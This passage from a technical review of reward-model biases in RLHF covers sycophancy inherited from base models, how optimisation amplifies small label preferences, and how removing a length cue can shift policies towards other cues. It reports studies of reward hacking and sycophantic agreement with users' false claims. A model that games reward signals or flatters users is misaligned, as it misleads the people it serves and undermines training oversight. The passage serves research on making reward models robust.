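Reward models may also inherit deference from the language models they start from. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open language models, from the pretrained base to the final release. They compared the probabilities the models gave each option in multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B".

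Every base model already shifted towards the claimed answer. The size of the shift depended on the source, and a professor's claim caused a larger shift than an unreliable stranger's. Base and released models agreed on the direction of 196 of 200 such comparisons between claims. But when the user objected after the model had answered, the base models mostly kept their answer, while the later versions gave it up much more often. In one model family, preference training made this less common than it had been after the preceding stage of fine-tuning.

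In the test by Fein and colleagues, the claim comes with the question, much as in the first situation, so pretraining could account for part of the effect they measured. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing reward models before and after preference training.

Yao and colleagues also separate how far the suggestion moves the model from how large a lead the correct answer had to begin with. An agreement rate combines the two. The same distinction applies to reward models. Suppose a suggestion adds 2 points to the score of the wrong answer. A model that originally scored the correct answer 3 points higher still ranks it first, while a model that scored it 1 point higher now ranks the wrong answer first, although both were equally sensitive to the suggestion. The differences between the five reward models may partly reflect differences in these initial leads.

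Mentioning an option without endorsing it, as in "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. Testing a reward model with the same kind of neutral mention would show how much of its apparent deference comes from the answer appearing in the prompt.

#### Amplification by optimisation

A small preference in the data can become a large one in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when this happens. With RLHF's usual penalty on drift, the ideal policy is

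π(*y*) ∝ π_base(*y*) × *e*^(β*r*)

where π_base(*y*) is the original probability of response *y*, *r* is its score, and a larger β means stronger optimisation.

Suppose a policy agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and labellers prefer the agreeing response in 60% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these choices scores agreement ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 points higher. Optimising the policy against this reward with β = 5 multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(5 × 0.41), or about 7.6, so the policy agrees 65% of the time. If labellers preferred the correction 60% of the time instead, the same optimisation would reduce agreement to about 3%.

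When scores vary within each group, the direction of the change depends on which group has the higher average value of *e*^(β*r*). This average gives extra weight to the highest scores, so under strong optimisation a few unusually high-scoring responses can reverse the direction of the change.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts containing a false belief. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. In best-of-N selection, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Averaging over all the prompts can therefore hide an increase in sycophancy on some of them.

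Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops optimisation from increasing agreement. It subtracts a fixed amount from the scores of agreeing responses, which would be 0.41 points in the example above. The correction applies only when the user's claim is false, so it needs a detector that can tell false claims from true ones, which the agreement probe failed to do. They didn't train a policy with this correction.

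### Preference for particular writing styles

Fein and colleagues also classify a preference for the writing style of particular language models as too complex for a linear edit. They measure style by how probable a language model finds a response. For language model *m*, the measure is

Δ*s*_m = *s*_m − median of *s* over the other language models

where *s* is the log-probability of the response divided by its length in bytes. Suppose a response has 400 bytes and a log-probability of −200 under one model, which gives −0.50 per byte. If the median for the others is −0.56, then Δ*s* is +0.06, so the response resembles this model's writing more than it resembles the others'. Subtracting the median removes the part of the probability that merely reflects how predictable the text is for every model.

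They computed this for ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 4,800 responses that 24 different models had written to real users' prompts, and correlated each measure with each reward model's scores. The average size of the correlations was between 0.08 and 0.12, depending on the reward model. Some individual correlations were larger, roughly 0.2 to 0.4. The highest was 0.37, between the scores of Skywork's smallest reward model and the measure for Qwen2.5-7B. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in score ranks, and one of 0.37 for about 14%.

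The reward models show no consistent preference for the style of their own base models. Skywork's Qwen 8B has a correlation of only 0.06 with its base, Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest Skywork model has a slightly negative correlation with its base. All five reward models, including DeBERTa, correlate most positively with Qwen2.5-7B.

Such a shared favourite could also reflect differences in quality. A capable language model may give relatively high probabilities to well-written answers, which a good reward model should also score highly. Several of the negative correlations involve the older Llama 2 models or the smallest Qwen model, which fits this explanation. But the newer Gemma 3 12B also has correlations near or below zero, which does not. To separate style from quality, one could rewrite the same answers in different models' styles, check that the content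 stayed the same, and compare the scores.

Fein and colleagues report no test of projection for style, but their classifier results suggest that it might have more effect than they expect. Before any edit, the classifiers separated styles with values of 0.66 to 0.85. After one direction was removed, those values fell to about 0.54 in four of the five models and to 0.62 in Skywork's Llama model. Most of the linearly readable information about style in those four models therefore lay along a single direction, much as it did for length. Whether removing that direction would also discard information about quality remains untested.

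## Does an edit hold once the scores are used for training?

A better benchmark result shows that an edit changed the scores of a fixed set of texts. Training a policy on the edited scores is a harder test, because the policy keeps generating new texts and shifts towards those that score highest. If length still raises the score in a way the edit missed, or if another spurious feature raises it, the policy can learn to exploit that even if no benchmark text shows the problem.

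Existing tests differ in how much of this search they allow. SteerRM's gains were measured on RM-Bench, which allows none. Fein and colleagues tested their length projection with best-of-N selection, which searches only N answers from an unchanged policy. Shinoda and colleagues trained policies on pairs labelled with CIRM, but the reward model never scored the answers those policies then wrote. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new answers at every step, and these can drift far from the texts used to build the edit.

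### How removing one cue changes another

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one cue can redirect optimisation towards others that correlate with it. Its authors include Fein and Lamparth, who worked on the length projection, and it re-tests their method.

The paper defines a reward model's reliance on each cue by fitting a weighted sum of cues to its scores on a fixed set of texts:

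*r* ≈ *g*₁φ₁ + … + *g*_Kφ_K

Here φ_k is the amount of cue *k* in a response and *g*_k is the reliance on it. A *single-axis mitigation* is any edit that brings one reliance closer to zero. The simplest kind subtracts that cue's term:

*r*′ = *r* − *g*₁φ₁

After the edit, reliance on the first cue is exactly zero on the fixed texts and reliance on the other cues is unchanged, so the edit always passes a check on those texts. A trained policy's behavior also depends on how the cues occur together in its own answers.

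Suppose a score depends on three properties, each measured in standard deviations from the average of the policy's original answers:

*r* = 1.0 × length + 0.8 × formatting + 0.6 × quality

Quality, length and formatting are normally distributed, quality is unrelated to the other two, and ρ is the correlation between length and formatting. As in the previous section, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(β*r*). With β = 1, average length rises by 1.0 + 0.8ρ and average formatting by 0.8 + 1.0ρ, because rewarding one cue also shifts the other when they are correlated. Removing the length term changes these shifts to 0.8ρ for length and 0.8 for formatting.

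| In the original answers | Shift in length | Shift in formatting | Shift in formatting, edited scores rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter ones have more formatting (ρ = −0.5) | 0.6 → −0.4 | 0.3 → 0.8 | 0.3 → 0.88 |
| No relation (ρ = 0) | 1.0 → 0 | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.8 → 1.13 |
| Longer ones have more formatting (ρ = 0.5) | 1.4 → 0.4 | 1.3 → 0.8 | 1.3 → 1.34 |

In the first row, removing the reward for long answers leads the policy to write short, heavily formatted ones instead, because that reward had limited formatting. In the third row, formatting falls because the policy writes fewer of the long answers that contained it.

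Removing the length term leaves the weight on formatting at 0.8, but it narrows the spread of the scores. Some reinforcement learning code divides scores by their spread in each batch, so a narrower spread scales up the remaining terms, here by a factor of 1.10 to 1.67. The policy then optimises both formatting and quality harder.

In this model, formatting stays where it was if it doesn't correlate with length in the policy's answers and the scores keep their scale. If the scores are rescaled, formatting stays there only if the reward model also places no weight on it. Weak optimisation makes all the shifts small.

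### Why a benchmark can't identify the outcome

The paper classifies edits by comparing the policies trained before and after them.

| True quality | Other spurious cues unchanged | Another spurious cue changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A change in either direction counts, so the third row of the formatting example would be neutral substitution even though formatting falls without rescaling. The category is therefore broader than its name suggests.

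According to the main theorem, the same edit to the same reward model can lead to success, contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, depending on the starting policy, while every score computed on the fixed texts stays identical. This holds even for a benchmark with access to the true quality of each text. The proof uses a score that adds up two spurious cues and quality, and four starting policies that differ only in how these properties correlate in their answers. Removing the reward for length raises quality if a policy's longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better.

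The other cue becomes less common in both of the proof's cases where it changes. Reversing the sign of one correlation would make it more common, and the argument would still hold.

The theorem shows that benchmarks can mislead, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the fixed texts differ from the starting policy's answers. If the texts are sampled from that policy, a developer can reweight them by *e*^(β*r*) to estimate the outcome of training, though the estimate is unreliable if the trained policy often gives answers that are rare in the sample.

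By a second theorem, which follows almost directly from the definitions, developers can tell the outcomes apart if they measure true quality and every spurious cue in both policies' answers. In practice, they have no exact measure of true quality, and a cue that nobody lists can still change.

### What happened when researchers trained a policy

The paper's main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The scores came from Skywork's newer Llama 8B reward model, minus a length penalty:

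*r*′ = *r* − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

The researchers ran four random seeds for each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. As λ increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with its score on that measure falling from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused both to change.

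The paper classifies this as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length. This is plausible, because hedges add words and Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to penalise them. But confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. The policy may just have left out details or working that helped it reach the right answer, in which case much of the damage is overcorrection.

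Fein and colleagues had also found little length preference in this reward model among answers to the same prompt, so the penalty mainly added a preference for short answers. If the experiment were repeated with a second penalty on stated confidence and accuracy still fell as far, rising confidence couldn't be the main cause.

The paper also re-tests local regression and the length projection, using best-of-N selection with five reward models. After local regression, the length preference that remained within prompts depended on the kind of prompt. The four recent models favoured shorter answers to AlpacaEval prompts, while all five favoured longer answers to maths prompts. These tests didn't track other cues, so they can't distinguish substitution from overcorrection.

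Another study in the paper tests for the correlations that substitution requires. It covers 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and prompt. This resembles the first row of the formatting example, so a length penalty could increase sycophancy. In the GRPO experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

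The paper surveys 30 published methods for correcting preference learning and finds that none reported enough to rule out substitution. Five of them, including the two re-tested corrections, showed quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve others improved a policy's quality but didn't track a stated list of other cues, and the rest didn't measure the change in a policy's quality. These gaps in the evidence don't prove that the methods failed.

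The paper recommends testing each edit with at least two starting policies from different model families, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. If quality falls, developers should repeat the test with weaker versions of the edit. If a weaker version improves quality, the full edit was too strong. If none does, the edit probably removed useful information about quality.

### Training the reward model to ignore a cue

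Developers can also discourage reliance on a cue, such as length, while they train the reward model. Training can change every weight, so if formatting also predicts the labels, the network can lower its loss by relying on formatting more. Subtracting a length term from a finished model doesn't carry this risk, because it leaves the reliance on formatting unchanged.

An early example is ODIN (2024), which uses a separate length head. In tests by Bu and colleagues, this removed the preference for length but reduced accuracy somewhat.

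#### Making scores independent of the cue

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aim for *counterfactual invariance*, which means that the score would stay the same if only the spurious cue changed. Testing this directly would require two versions of each response that differ only in the cue. They instead enforce statistical independence between the scores and the cue, a weaker condition that counterfactual invariance implies under their causal assumptions.

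For length, they sort responses into *M* groups and add a penalty to the usual pairwise loss:

*L* = *L*_pair + λ Σ MMD(*P*_m, *P*_m′)

*P*_m is the distribution of scores in group *m*, and the sum runs over pairs of groups. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are, so it can detect differences in spread as well as in the average. A *conditional* version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, so it can preserve the difference in score between them even if chosen responses tend to be longer.

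To test sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning and sampled 50 answers per prompt. With a standard reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

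This is a real optimisation test, but it measures the use of a stock phrase more than sycophancy, because the user suggests the correct answer in every prompt and the phrase is therefore always true. The measure is also strict. A policy that used the phrase in 49 of 50 answers would count as not using it.

The penalty's side effect on accuracy depended on the version and the dataset. In a separate test on film reviews, each reward model learned from data that linked positive reviews to a topic such as music. Policies trained with the standard reward model correctly classified 73.9% of reviews that mentioned the topic. The conditional version reduced the bias but lowered accuracy to 57.6%, while the unconditional version raised accuracy to 88.0%. On restaurant reviews, both versions raised accuracy to over 97%.

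#### Fitting the length bias first

A score can have no linear correlation with length and still depend on it. If responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 2 and 0, the correlation is zero, but the medium-length response scores highest.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, address this with a small side network. They first train a standard reward model. The side network then receives only the length of each response and learns to produce an output that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score. In the final stage, the two networks take turns training, eight steps at a time. The reward model minimises

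*L* = *L*_pair + |correlation(*r*, *r̂*)|

where *r̂* is the side network's output. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or fell slightly.

#### Training on rewritten answers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method for training reward models without specifying any spurious cues. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers so that one quality gets better or worse. The reward model learns from these pairs which differences should count.

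Crome also uses *neutral* pairs, which place two answers under an unrelated question and label them as a tie. Neither answer is relevant any more, so differences in length or style shouldn't affect the score. If *P* is the Bradley–Terry probability that the first answer wins, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log *P* + log(1 − *P*)]

This is smallest when the two scores are equal.

With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%. A simpler method that adds responses from other prompts reached 83.5%. Crome's largest gain was in safety, from 69.3% to 84.1%. Some of that gain could come from the rewriting model's knowledge of safety rather than from the reward model ignoring spurious cues.

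In best-of-N selection with *N* = 4, GPT-4 preferred the response Crome chose in 28.1% of comparisons and the one the standard reward model chose in 13.9%. With *N* = 32, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Crome therefore won about 67% of decided comparisons in both cases, so its advantage neither shrank nor grew with more candidates. Reinforcement learning would search much further than best-of-32.

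### Is it better to train or to correct afterwards?

Zhao and colleagues compared ODIN and their own method with a length penalty subtracted from a standard reward model's score. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. The win rates adjust for length and compare each policy with the same starting model.

| Reward model | Accuracy, better answer longer | Accuracy, better answer shorter | Win rate, best of 8 | Win rate, DPO |
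|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.7 | 56.9 | 68.3 | 58.6 |
| Length penalty | 79.8 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 57.7 |
| ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 71.4 | 58.9 |
| Side network | 73.6 | 65.7 | 72.6 | 62.2 |

The side network also gave the highest win rates with Gemma 2 9B, and the highest unadjusted win rates with both base models. Overall accuracy on the preference data hardly differed between methods, so accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement.

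The comparison favours training, but the length penalty was weak. It changed accuracy by only one or two points in the Qwen columns, so the methods differ in how much they correct as well as how. A length penalty did much better in the DPO experiments by Shinoda and colleagues. A fairer test would tune the methods to remove the same amount of length preference.

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with a standard reward model plus a length penalty, this time using reinforcement learning. Both versions of their method generally gave higher win rates across many training settings. The two comparisons don't include edits inside the network, such as projection, CIRM or SteerRM, so they don't show whether training beats those methods.

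### Using located circuits to guide training

In *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, Liu (2025) proposes combining the two approaches. A *circuit* is a group of network components that work together on a task. Liu suggests that reward models have circuits for rare kinds of input, and that policies exploit these circuits because the circuits received little training.

The method would find neurons that are more active on rare inputs, group those that are active together, and use activation patching to check that they affect the score. It would then rate each of these groups, or circuits, by how inconsistent its activations are, how much small changes to it move the score, and how few rare inputs activate it. Developers would add training examples that activate the weakest circuits and penalise variation in those circuits' activity.

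Liu reports no experiments, so the whole proposal is untested, including the assumption that such circuits exist in reward models. The proposal also targets rare inputs rather than common cues such as length and formatting.

Some details would need to change before a trial. The loss on added examples requires a target score for each one, which preference pairs don't supply. A circuit could also avoid the penalty on variation entirely by giving the same output for every rare input, good or bad.
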